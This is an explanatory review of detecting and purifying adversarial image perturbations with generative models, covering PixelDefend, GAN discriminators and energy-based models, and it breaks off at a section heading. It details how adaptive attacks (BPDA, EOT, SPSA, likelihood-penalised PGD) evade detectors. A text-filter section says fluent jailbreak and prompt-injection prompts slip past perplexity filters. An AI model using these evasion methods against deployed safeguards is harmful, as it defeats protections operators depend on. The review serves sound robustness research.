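# Detecting and removing adversarial perturbations with generative models of clean data: GANs and energy-based models

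## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what could a model of clean data do about it?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier err. For example, an attacker can alter a photograph's pixel values so slightly that a person sees the same picture, but a neural network that had labelled it correctly now misclassifies it, often with high confidence. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep networks fail in this way, and they have proposed many defences. The most widely studied defence trains the classifier on attacked images. Another family of defences leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate generative model on clean data alone.

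A generative model learns the distribution that its training examples came from. It can produce new examples or, in some designs, compute how probable a given example is. Researchers hope to use such a model to detect an attacked input as improbable, or to move it back to where clean inputs lie. The main candidates have been generative adversarial networks (GANs), energy-based models and, more recently, diffusion models.

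### Classifier, budget and robust accuracy

A classifier takes an input x, returns one number for each class, and predicts the class with the largest number. For an image, x is a list of pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Much of the work on these defences uses CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as ships, cats and lorries. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so x has 3,072 coordinates. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adversarial example as an input that is close to a real image under some measure of distance and whose predicted label differs from the true label.

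Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A budget ε caps whichever norm the evaluator has chosen. On CIFAR-10 the standard ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each of the 3,072 values by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. The customary ℓ2 budget is 0.5, which would let the attacker change one value by half its range if all the others stayed the same. The ℓ∞ budget allows a larger total change when the changes are spread over the whole image. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Figures below refer to CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget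 of 8/255 unless otherwise stated.

Robust accuracy is meant to be the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Nobody can search all the permitted perturbations of an image, so evaluators run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that are still labelled correctly. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that an attack weaker than the best possible one gives only an upper bound on the true figure, so a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. For comparison, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists an ordinarily trained network with no defence that labels 94.78% of clean test images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones.

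### How gradient attacks work

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly its output fits the true label. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise that loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the direction: for every pixel value, it states how fast the loss rises as the value rises. Over a short distance the loss changes by roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the change in that coordinate. Under an ℓ∞ budget the way to make this sum as large as possible is to push every coordinate by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

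x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. Each coordinate contributes little, but 3,072 small contributions add up. The attack needs only one gradient per image, but it relies on a straight-line approximation of the loss across the entire budget. Where the loss surface curves, the step can land somewhere harmless. Training can even produce networks whose loss surfaces curve in this way, which is called *catastrophic overfitting*. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained on one-step attacks at 8/255 kept 84.89% clean accuracy but had 0.00% accuracy under a stronger set of attacks. At half that budget, the same recipe gave 61.58%.

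An iterated attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard version, starts from a random point within the budget. At each step, it moves every coordinate by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign, then returns any coordinate that has gone beyond ε to the limit. Because it follows the curve of the loss surface, it finds perturbations that a single step misses. Ten steps are common for training a classifier, while Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 to test other people's defences. For benchmarking, most researchers now use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning and includes refined versions of PGD and a random search that uses no gradients. The choice of attack can change the result substantially. One network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation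 Ratio* scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

### Adversarial training as the yardstick

The obvious defence against a known attack is to train on the images it produces. Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss after an attacker has perturbed each image to maximise its loss within the budget. In practice, the trainer perturbs every batch with a few steps of PGD and updates the weights on the result. Athalye and colleagues tested the 2018 version by Madry and colleagues and could not invalidate its claims, whereas the claims of most contemporary defences failed. RobustBench now lists that model's accuracy under attack as 44.04%.

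The best figure has since risen to about 74%. In April 2026, the top network on the leaderboard was from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still lists it first. Two other papers give higher figures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse, a modification of the same network, as the most robust model, at 75.28%, but RobustBench records that a more suitable attack lowers this to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. The researchers ran that test themselves, and the leaderboard did not include their model in April 2026, but the figure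 is plausible and only about a point above the listed record.

A perfect score is probably out of reach for any defence. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and found that accuracy flattens near 90% as computing power increases. In a small study, people's accuracy on attacked images also levelled off near 90%, because attacks within the 8/255 limit had changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that they no longer fitted their original labels. The remaining gap on this benchmark is therefore closer to 16 points than 26.

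The drawbacks of adversarial training explain much of the interest in alternatives. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute per iteration as ordinary training. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 41 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture and found an average loss of 7.92 percentage points. Finally, Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ perturbations gives limited robustness when the attacker uses another measure of distance.

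The network at the top of the leaderboard, though, trained on 300 million synthetic images, which Bartoldson and colleagues drew from generative models of CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues measured how much such images help by varying the ratio of generated to real images. With only real CIFAR-10 images, one of their networks reached 56.85% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD; with nine generated images for every real one, it reached 73.77%. A model of clean data is evidently very useful for producing training images. Whether it can also protect a classifier in use is a separate question.

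### Reject, purify or classify

There are three ways to put a clean-data model on guard.

A defender can use a model of clean data to reject suspicious inputs. The defender scores how well each input fits the model and rejects those whose fit is worse than a set threshold. This doesn't change the classifier's answers on the inputs that are accepted. However, unusual clean images also fit the model poorly, so the defender has to choose how many false alarms to tolerate.

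A model of clean data can purify every input before it reaches the classifier, changing it to try to remove the perturbation and keep the content. PixelDefend, an early system, nudges pixels towards values that are more probable under its model, while Defense-GAN replaces the whole image with the nearest one that its GAN can produce. The classifier always returns an answer, but purification also alters clean images, and a purifier that smooths away fine detail will somewhat reduce accuracy on them.

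A model of clean data can also serve as the classifier. A generative classifier models how images of each class are distributed and applies Bayes' rule, so the probability of class y given image x is proportional to p(x | y) · p(y). The predicted label is the class whose model best accounts for the whole image. An ordinary classifier only has to find features that separate the classes, and an attacker can exploit those that work well on clean data but mean nothing to a person.

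The attraction is easy to see when set against the costs of adversarial training. Nobody has to run an attack during training, so the defence has no built-in preference for one norm or budget. With rejection or purification, the owner of an accurate classifier can keep it and place the new component in front, and one purifier could in principle serve several classifiers. (A generative classifier gives up this advantage, because it replaces the existing one.)

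### What the idea takes for granted

The approach relies on the assumptions that clean data occupy a small region of the space of possible inputs and that attacks push inputs out of that region. Machine-learning researchers often call this region the data manifold and picture it as a thin, curved sheet in a space of many dimensions.

Clean images almost certainly occupy a very small region of the space of possible images. A CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. An image picked at random from among them looks like television static.

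The claim that attacks leave the region is much bolder, but there is a decent argument for it. A gradient attack changes the image to increase the classifier's loss, regardless of whether the result still resembles a photograph. If photographs form a thin sheet, almost every direction leads off it, so a step chosen to increase the loss very likely will too.

But the argument covers only attackers who ignore the sheet, not one who looks for a perturbation along it. There is reason to think some such perturbations exist. The ordinary network on RobustBench mislabels about one in nineteen clean test images. Those images are in the clean region by definition, so being in the region does not guarantee a correct label. As with the altered horse, a perturbation may also move an image towards something people would call by another name, and even a perfect model of clean data may then be unable to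 tell the result from a clean image.

The small size of adversarial perturbations is also a practical problem. Two photographs of the same cat, taken a second apart, can differ by far more than 8/255 (about 3% of the pixel range) in many pixels. A useful model has to distinguish a 3% shift in the wrong direction from much larger natural shifts, so it needs a very precise estimate of where the clean region ends.

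### What a generative model returns for an input

How a defender can measure fit depends on the kind of model. Some models compute a normalised density, a probability (or probability per unit of volume) that sums to one over all possible inputs. Autoregressive models do this by treating an image as a sequence of values and multiplying together the probability of each value given all the earlier ones (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021, *Generative Models for Security*). Normalising flows do it by using an invertible network to map images to a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and correcting for how much the network stretches or squeezes space.

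A GAN generates samples but doesn't provide a probability density. Its generator turns random numbers into images, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator improves by learning to fool the discriminator. An energy-based model assigns every input a number called its energy, where lower energy means higher probability. Turning energies into actual probabilities requires a constant that takes too much computation to calculate.

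A defender uses each kind of model differently. With a density, the defender can set a threshold on it directly, but in thousands of dimensions a high density is a poor guide to whether an input is typical. With a GAN, the defender has to search for the generated image closest to the input. An energy-based model can compare how probable two inputs are, and its gradient shows how to change an image to make it more probable, so it suits purification.

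### Attackers who know about the defence

The attacks described so far target a classifier with no defence. In an oblivious attack, the attacker still computes the perturbation against the classifier alone, ignoring any purifier or detector that has been added. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the perturbation with full knowledge of the defence, including the weights of any auxiliary model. If the defence draws random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the particular draw. Withstanding oblivious attacks is weak evidence that a defence works, since a determined attacker would study the system first. The defender also has to show that no working attack exists, because a single one is enough to refute the defence.

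An adaptive attacker wants to run PGD on the whole pipeline, purifier g followed by classifier f, which requires the gradient of f(g(x)). Purifiers often make a usable gradient hard to obtain. Some contain steps that have no useful derivative, such as rounding. Others run an optimisation loop of dozens or hundreds of steps, and the gradient can vanish or explode as it passes back through them. PGD then stalls, and the measured robust accuracy is high because the attack is broken. Athalye and colleagues called this problem obfuscated gradients. They found it in seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference, and their repaired attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part.

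One of their repairs is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real purifier in the forward direction, so the classifier receives the same input it would in use. When computing the gradient, the attacker replaces the purifier with a simpler function that behaves similarly and has a clean derivative. A good purifier returns nearly the image it received, g(x) ≈ x, so the attacker can treat it as the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The attacker then purifies the image, takes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies the resulting step to the original. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many iterations the errors matter less than the general direction. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in the forward pass as well, the attack became much weaker or failed altogether.

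MeanSparse, the modification that briefly seemed to lead the leaderboard, is a small component whose apparent benefit disappeared under BPDA. It suppresses small variations in the network's internal features, and gradients cannot pass through the variations it flattens. It appeared to raise the best network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but with BPDA the accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse.

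Attackers need a different method when a purifier is random. Many purifiers add noise, so the same image comes out slightly different on each run, and the gradient from one run partly reflects that run's noise. A perturbation tuned to one run may fail on the next. With expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker runs the defence many times on the same image, averages the gradients, and steps in that direction. Because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, this approximates the gradient of the classifier's expected output. The computation required grows with the number of runs. If a purifier is both random and hard to differentiate, the attacker needs BPDA and EOT together.

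Neither method is a guarantee. Croce and colleagues warn that BPDA with the identity as its substitute can be weak against long iterative procedures, so a stronger attack may still break a defence that survives it. Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack is not working properly, such as a one-step attack beating an iterated one, or an attack without gradients beating one with them. Another sign is that an attack with an unlimited perturbation budget sometimes fails. It should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the image with a different one.

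Careful attacks can greatly lower a defence's measured robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run an iterative procedure on each input at test time, several of them purifiers. The reported robust accuracy was too high for all nine, and four made an already robust classifier less robust. For one purifier, which used an auxiliary network trained on unlabelled data, robust accuracy fell from the reported 51.02% to 3.7%. That purifier also took 518 times as long to run as the classifier alone.

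RobustBench excludes defences that are random or that optimise while classifying, which includes most purifiers, because AutoAttack cannot measure them reliably. The 74% figure for adversarial training therefore comes from a common test with published rules, while a purifier's figure usually comes from an evaluation designed for that one defence.

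## Do adversarial inputs look improbable to a density model?

A density model usually assigns low probability to perturbed images if the attacker ignored the model when making them. But an attacker who takes the model into account can make perturbed images to which it assigns higher probability than the original photographs.

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, proposed that attacked images lie mostly where the training distribution has low probability. They started from the observation that an image that fools one network often fools others, which suggests that the cause lies partly in the image. If attacked images fall where training examples are scarce, classifiers trained on the same data will tend to fail on them together. They compare this to training a network on handwritten digits and testing it on photographs of house numbers.

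### How PixelCNN scores an image

To test the hypothesis, Song and colleagues needed a density for each image. They used PixelCNN, an autoregressive network that works through an image row by row from the top left corner. For each colour value, it outputs 256 probabilities, one per possible level. The probability of the whole image is the usual autoregressive product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x₃₀₇₂ | x₁, …, x₃₀₇₁)

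The chain rule of probability makes this factorisation exact for any distribution, so the only approximation is in the network's estimates of the factors.

The product is a tiny number, so researchers instead report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of coordinates. A lower score means a more probable image. An image whose values each had a probability of 1/8 would score 3, because 1/8 = 2⁻³. Clean CIFAR-10 test images average about 3.0 under PixelCNN, while a uniform guess over the 256 levels would score 8.

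A perturbation tends to raise the score because it disturbs regularities that the network has learned. In a patch of clear sky, each value is easy to predict from its neighbours, so a shift of eight steps makes it improbable. Song and colleagues trained their PixelCNN only on clean images, without information about the classifier or the attacks. They attacked a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, with four methods, including the fast gradient sign method and an iterated attack close to PGD. The perturbed images had systematically lower likelihoods than the clean ones.

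### How big is a big difference in likelihood?

An ordinary difference between images can produce an enormous likelihood ratio. A rise of 0.1 bits per dimension, over 3,072 coordinates, adds about 307 bits. Each bit halves the probability, so the image becomes 2³⁰⁷, or roughly 10⁹², times less probable. Clean images differ among themselves by far more. Song and colleagues found that 175 of 10,000 clean test images scored above 4.5 bits per dimension, at least 1.5 worse than average. This gap is about 4,600 bits, fifteen times as large. A busy clean photograph may therefore score worse than an attacked picture of a plain sky.

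What matters to a defender is how unusual a score is among clean images. The researchers measured this with a p-value based on rank. They scored all N training images, counted the number T that were no more probable than the new input, and calculated:

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 499 of them are no more probable than the input, its p-value is 500/50,001, or about 1%. For an input that comes from the training distribution, every rank is equally likely, so a defender who rejects everything below 1% will reject about 1% of clean inputs. That rate holds even if PixelCNN's densities are inaccurate, provided it scores new clean images much as it scores its training images. It did so on CIFAR-10, where the p-values of clean test images were almost uniform.

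The guarantee covers only false alarms. How often an attacked image receives a low p-value depends on the attack. The test is also one-sided, so an image more probable than every training image gets a p-value of 1 and passes. Song and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that PixelCNN is "only sensitive in one direction".

Their results for random noise also fit the hypothesis poorly. When they added random noise of up to eight steps to each value, 9,874 of 10,000 images scored above 4.5, but the ResNet still labelled 87.3% correctly, compared with 92.0% of clean images. An image can therefore be very improbable without causing an error. The researchers reply that this tolerance of noise comes from the design of common networks, not from the data. They describe a classifier that copies the ResNet for images scoring below 4.5 and guesses at random for the rest. By their estimate, it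 would be 90.6% accurate on clean images and 11.0% accurate on noisy ones. This is a fair argument about what a classifier could do, but a defender has to protect the classifiers that people use. For those, low density indicates noise more than it indicates a likely error, so a detector could flag a grainy but harmless photograph.

### When the attacker optimises likelihood too

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, repeated the detection experiment and then attacked the detector. Their PixelCNN gave clean test images an average of 3.02 bits per dimension. A threshold of 4.68 rejected 1% of clean images and caught 99.7% of images produced by an oblivious PGD attack.

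The adaptive attack needed one extra term. The original attack minimises a margin, J(x): the classifier's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means that the classifier is wrong. Uesato and colleagues added the negative log-likelihood under PixelCNN, with a weight λ:

minimise J(x) + λ · (−log p(x)), keeping every coordinate within ε of the original

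They ran standard PGD on this sum. Each step now moved the image towards both a wrong label and a higher probability. At the same threshold, the detector caught 0% of the attacked images.

The threshold lies 1.66 bits per dimension above the clean average, so an average image could become less probable by about 5,100 bits before the detector flagged it. Some of the attacked images were even more probable than their originals. The number of dimensions probably helps explain this. An attacker can adjust 3,072 values, and changing the label uses only some of that freedom, so the rest can go toward making the image more probable.

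The low-density hypothesis was therefore a good description of the attacks researchers had been running. Those attacks produced inputs in improbable regions because nothing in their objective discouraged it.

### PixelDefend as a purifier

Song and colleagues also used PixelCNN to repair images. PixelDefend looks for the most probable image within a set distance of the one it receives:

maximise p(x*) subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

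An exact search for the most probable image within ε_defend of the input would take far too much computation, and when the researchers tried a standard gradient-based optimiser, it usually made the images less probable. They instead used greedy decoding, which goes through the colour values in PixelCNN's order. For each value, it computes the probabilities of all 256 levels given the values already purified, then picks the most probable level within ε_defend of the input level. With ε_defend set to 16 steps, it has at most 33 levels to choose from. It doesn't revise earlier choices, so it may miss the most probable image overall. PixelDefend purified 3.6 images per second on one graphics processor.

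The purifier's budget must be at least as large as the attacker's for the original image to be among the candidates. With a budget of 16 steps against an attack of 8, the candidates always include the original, but also a vast number of other images. Too large a budget would push every input towards the same few highly probable pictures and erase its content.

In the reported results, purification lowered the ResNet's clean accuracy from 92% to 85% but raised its accuracy under the strongest attack tried from 0% to 46%. Song and colleagues also combined PixelDefend with a classifier trained on one-step attacks, and left images unchanged if they were already probable enough. This version reached 70%, while the best rival defence they tested reached 32%. Taken at face value, that 2017 result would be close to today's adversarial-training record of about 74%.

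These figures came from attacks on the classifier alone. The researchers also tried to attack the whole system by running gradients back through the purification step, but the gradients vanished, and the 100 images they generated in ten hours of computing failed to fool it. They argued that an adaptive attack should be hard in principle because PixelCNN and the classifier are trained separately, so the changes that raise an image's probability should have little to do with those that cause a wrong label. The joint attack by Uesato and colleagues is strong evidence against this argument, because it raised the images' probability and caused wrong labels at the same time.

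Athalye and colleagues avoided the vanishing gradients with BPDA. When PixelDefend protected an ordinarily trained classifier with 95% clean accuracy, their attack cut its robust accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%. They also tested PixelDefend with an adversarially trained classifier, as Song and colleagues had recommended, and found the combination no more robust than that classifier alone.

Uesato and colleagues attacked without using the system's gradients. Their method, SPSA, randomly nudges every coordinate of the image up or down, runs the complete defence once with the nudge added and once with it subtracted, and compares the two losses. The difference shows whether that random direction helps the attack. Averaging many comparisons estimates the gradient, even for a procedure that has no usable derivative. In their tests, PixelDefend's accuracy fell from 75% against the oblivious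 attack to 10% against SPSA.

Neither team attacked an exact copy of the original system. Athalye and colleagues used PixelCNN++, a later version of the density model, because a trained one was available. Uesato and colleagues replaced greedy decoding with gradient steps, which raised the likelihood once their model described pixel values with smooth curves instead of 256 separate levels. This difference may be why they started from 75% rather than 46%. Still, the implementations are probably not to blame for the failures, because two reconstructions ended up at almost the same accuracy under two unrelated attacks. The true accuracy may be lower still, because SPSA takes a lot of computation to run against PixelDefend and a longer search could find more failures.

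The version that leaves probable images alone has another weakness. On CIFAR-10, it skips any image that scores below 3.2 bits per dimension, so an attacker who keeps the score under that limit avoids purification. This looks feasible because the average clean image scores about 3.0, and some images became more probable under the joint attack.

### Earlier detectors

Before PixelDefend appeared, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and bypassed all of them. Three used an extra neural network to recognise attacked images. Three looked for anomalies in principal components, the directions in which data vary most. The others used statistical tests, blurring or randomness inside the classifier. None used a deep density model of whole images, but several relied on the same intuition that attacked inputs have a different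 distribution from clean ones.

Kernel density estimation was the detection method closest to a likelihood threshold. It measures how near the classifier's internal features for an input lie to those of training images with the same predicted label. Inputs in sparsely populated regions get low scores. When Carlini and Wagner compared each CIFAR-10 test image with an attacked copy, the copy had the higher density score in 80% of cases, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector. A density estimate that measures density in the wrong space can evidently fail even without an adaptive attack.

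On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the same detector did catch oblivious attacks. Carlini and Wagner got past it by adding a penalty whenever an attacked digit's density fell below the median for training images. The average perturbation had to grow from 2.05 to 3.81 in Euclidean length, enough for people to begin to notice it. An attacker who aims for a density near the median could also evade a detector that rejects images for looking too probable as well as too improbable.

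Another detector flagged images with unusual values in the last principal components, those that account for the least variation. It worked on MNIST because of the dataset's blank borders. The pixels around the edge of an MNIST image are nearly always zero, so the last components mostly describe the border, and standard attacks changed those pixels. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images on that dataset. Even on MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by leaving the later components unchanged.

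The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the classifier and checked whether its predictions stayed consistent. It caught 95% of oblivious attacks on CIFAR-10 and still caught 60% of the first adaptive attack's inputs. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's weakness to a badly scaled objective, wrote a new one that attacked many random versions of the network together, and succeeded 98% of the time. The perturbations had to be about five times larger than usual on CIFAR-10 but remained imperceptible.

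Keeping the detector's weights secret didn't help much either. For one of the detectors that used an extra network, Carlini and Wagner trained the real system on half of the training data and gave the attacker a model trained on the other half. Attacks built against the attacker's model fooled the real system 98% of the time, with perturbations only 4% larger than those needed against an undefended classifier.

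They advised testing detectors on more datasets than just MNIST, using strong iterated attacks and attackers who know the defence, and reporting the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate. The false-positive rate matters because clean inputs normally far outnumber attacks. At a service that receives a million clean images a day, even a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms a day.

### What recent detection papers test

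*FlowPure* (2025) still draws on the low-density idea. It uses a continuous normalising flow, which moves an image gradually along a learned path, and proposes that attacked images start with a higher velocity than clean ones because they lie off the data manifold. *FlowPure* tests its purifier against attackers who are unaware of the defence and attackers who know it fully, but describes its detection results as preliminary.

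Detection studies vary in the attackers they consider. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) looks for attacks on models that process images and text. It sets its threshold for a 2% false-positive rate and tests on the same dataset, on a different dataset and with a different attack method. The last two settings help check whether a detector generalises, but an unfamiliar attack is much easier to withstand than one optimised against the detector.

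*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) presents a detector that looks for suspicious patterns across queries from attackers who can only send queries and observe the answers. The paper includes an adaptive attack that succeeded only by adding a lot of noise, and argues that any other adaptive attack would also need a lot of noise. The argument may be right, but it is weaker evidence than a test. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade the randomised detector also seemed to show that evasion was difficult.

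*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested four established types of detector on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, attacking each detector through its own score with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. One uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an input's internal features lie from those typical of a class, which amounts to fitting a simple Gaussian density to clean data. The others use the classifier's confidence, an energy calculated from its outputs, and its internal activations. With thresholds set to reject 5% of clean images, none of the four caught more than 2.4% of the attacks.

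On CIFAR-10, the attacked images stayed under the detection threshold, and nearly all of them looked more normal to the Mahalanobis detector than nearly all the clean ones. The detector rated a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one only 0.55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Similarly, some images in the PixelCNN experiment became more probable than their originals.

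Vashagh and Razavi-Far propose a detector that does better. They train a second network, the verifier, on images that both fool the classifier and challenge the verifier. The system rejects an input if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's predicted label. The detector caught 39% to 47% of adaptive ℓ∞ attacks, depending on the dataset. Under an ℓ2 attack, detection fell to 2% to 3% on two of the three datasets, including CIFAR-10. This was a severe test, because the attack had a budget of 3.0, six times the customary ℓ2 limit.

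The gain came from training the verifier on attacks, without which it missed 99.8% of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. The verifier is therefore close to an adversarially trained classifier used for detection, and its results are weak evidence for detectors that learn from clean data alone. *GraphRectify* (2026), by the same two researchers, studies how to transfer a detector from one network to another. Its final evaluation also uses attacks that target the classifier and the detector together.

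### Perplexity filters for text

Language models offer a similar test for prompts that an attacker has optimised by machine. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It is based on the average negative log-likelihood per token (a word or part of a word) and plays the same role as bits per dimension. A filter can score the whole prompt or, as *Broken-Token* (2025) describes, score successive stretches of it so that a short odd passage stands out. The defender has to set the threshold high enough to let ordinary prompts through. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for example, uses the lowest threshold that passes every original prompt. These filters work well on the gibberish that some automated attacks produce. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports excellent detection of such text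 but poor detection of readable attacks, and warns that no single threshold or window length may suit every topic. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tried five thresholds on more than 3,000 records of fluent prompts, and the perplexity test flagged none of them, although 346 of the attacks succeeded. An attacker using fluent prompts may not even need to optimise against the filter, because fluent writing already has low perplexity.

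## What does a GAN learn about clean data, and can it score an input?

A GAN gives a defender two possible ways to detect adversarial inputs. The discriminator scores any image between 0 and 1, and the generator's range, the set of all images it can produce, is the GAN's model of clean data. But unlike PixelCNN, neither network assigns a probability to an input, because of the GAN's training objective.

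### The game between the two networks

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) set up training as a contest over a single quantity. The generator G turns a latent code z, a list of random numbers from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, into an image G(z), and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. With 𝔼 for an average, the objective is:

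min over G, max over D: 𝔼[log D(x)] + 𝔼[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over training images x and the second over latent codes z. D raises the total by returning values near 1 for training images and near 0 for generated ones. G affects only the second term, and lowers it by producing images that D scores highly. Training alternates between one or more gradient steps for D and one for G. Early in training, the generated images are crude and D gives them scores very close to 0, which leaves G almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest that G maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which gives a much stronger gradient at that stage.

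### The best possible discriminator

Suppose the generator stays fixed, and write p_G(x) for the density of its outputs. An image x then contributes this much to the objective:

p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_G(x) · log(1 − D(x))

A sufficiently flexible discriminator can choose its value at each image separately. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p_data(x) / D(x) = p_G(x) / (1 − D(x)), and so:

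D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

A toy case with individual probabilities for four images shows what this formula measures.

| Image | p_data | p_G | Best D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common photograph | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Rare photograph | 0.000003 | 0.000001 | 0.75 |
| Common photograph that the generator produces too often | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Image that neither source produces | 0 | 0 | any value |

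The first two photographs get the same score, although one is 10,000 times as probable as the other. The third is as probable as the first but scores much lower, only because the generator overproduces it. The discriminator estimates the ratio of the clean data's density to the density of the generator it trained against. A defender who rejected low-scoring inputs would therefore reject the third photograph because of a flaw in the generator.

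If training succeeded completely, the generator's distribution would match the data and the discriminator D would output 1/2 on every clean image. Training usually stops short of this. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the usual conditions for global convergence fail when the generator and discriminator are both neural networks. A trained discriminator can therefore still rank images to some extent, but its ranking reflects how they differ from the generator's remaining mistakes.

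The last row of the table matters most for detecting attacks. Where both densities are zero, D's output doesn't affect the objective, and Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that D need not be defined there. A trained network still returns a number, which depends on how it extrapolates from the images it was trained on. A photograph with an adversarial perturbation is close to this case, because the training set doesn't contain such images and the generator isn't trained to produce them. The discriminator may give it a low score, but training doesn't ensure that it will.

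### Changing the loss

The Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator with a critic f, which can return any number. Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*, give its objective as the difference between two averages:

max over f: 𝔼[f(x)] − 𝔼[f(G(z))], with |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

The constraint stops the critic from raising the objective just by scaling up its scores. The objective's maximum is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The generator is trained to reduce this distance.

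The constraint both helps and hurts a detector. With Euclidean distance, a perturbation within the 8/255 budget has a length of at most 1.74, so it can change the critic's score by at most 1.74 in either direction. This limits how far an attacker can raise a bad score, but also how far an attack can lower a good one. Clean photographs usually lie much further apart than 1.74, so their scores can vary by more than an attack could cause. If the generator matches the data, the two averages cancel for every critic, so the objective no longer favours one critic over another.

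*Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhao, Mathieu and LeCun, 2016) treats the discriminator's output as an energy. The discriminator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and the energy is the reconstruction error. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises that of generated ones up to a margin m. Using this energy as an anomaly score has the same problem at the ideal solution. Zhao and colleagues prove that the energy is then constant wherever real data occur and can take any value between 0 and m where they don't. In practice, an autoencoder may still reconstruct familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, but the objective doesn't guarantee it.

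### Why the generator has no usable likelihood

The generator seems more promising because its outputs are supposed to follow the clean distribution, but its latent codes often have only 100 to 512 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. With a 100-number code, the possible outputs form a surface of at most 100 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space. That surface fills none of the space's volume, just as an infinitely thin pencil line can wind across a whole page and cover none of its area.

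Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models* that the generator's density is zero everywhere off this surface. Almost every real photograph lies at least slightly off it, so a clean photograph and its attacked copy almost always both have density zero, and comparing their densities can't show which one was attacked. A density on the surface itself can be calculated from how much the generator stretches the latent space around a code, but it is measured per unit of surface and doesn't extend to images off the surface.

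Adding a little Gaussian noise to every output, as Geng and colleagues do, gives every image some density. That density depends heavily on the distance to nearby outputs and on the chosen noise level. Goodfellow and colleagues used a related method to evaluate their own GANs. They generated many samples, placed a small Gaussian around each, and measured the density of test images under the resulting distribution. They warned that these estimates vary a lot and work poorly in high dimensions.

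### A range that is too small and too large

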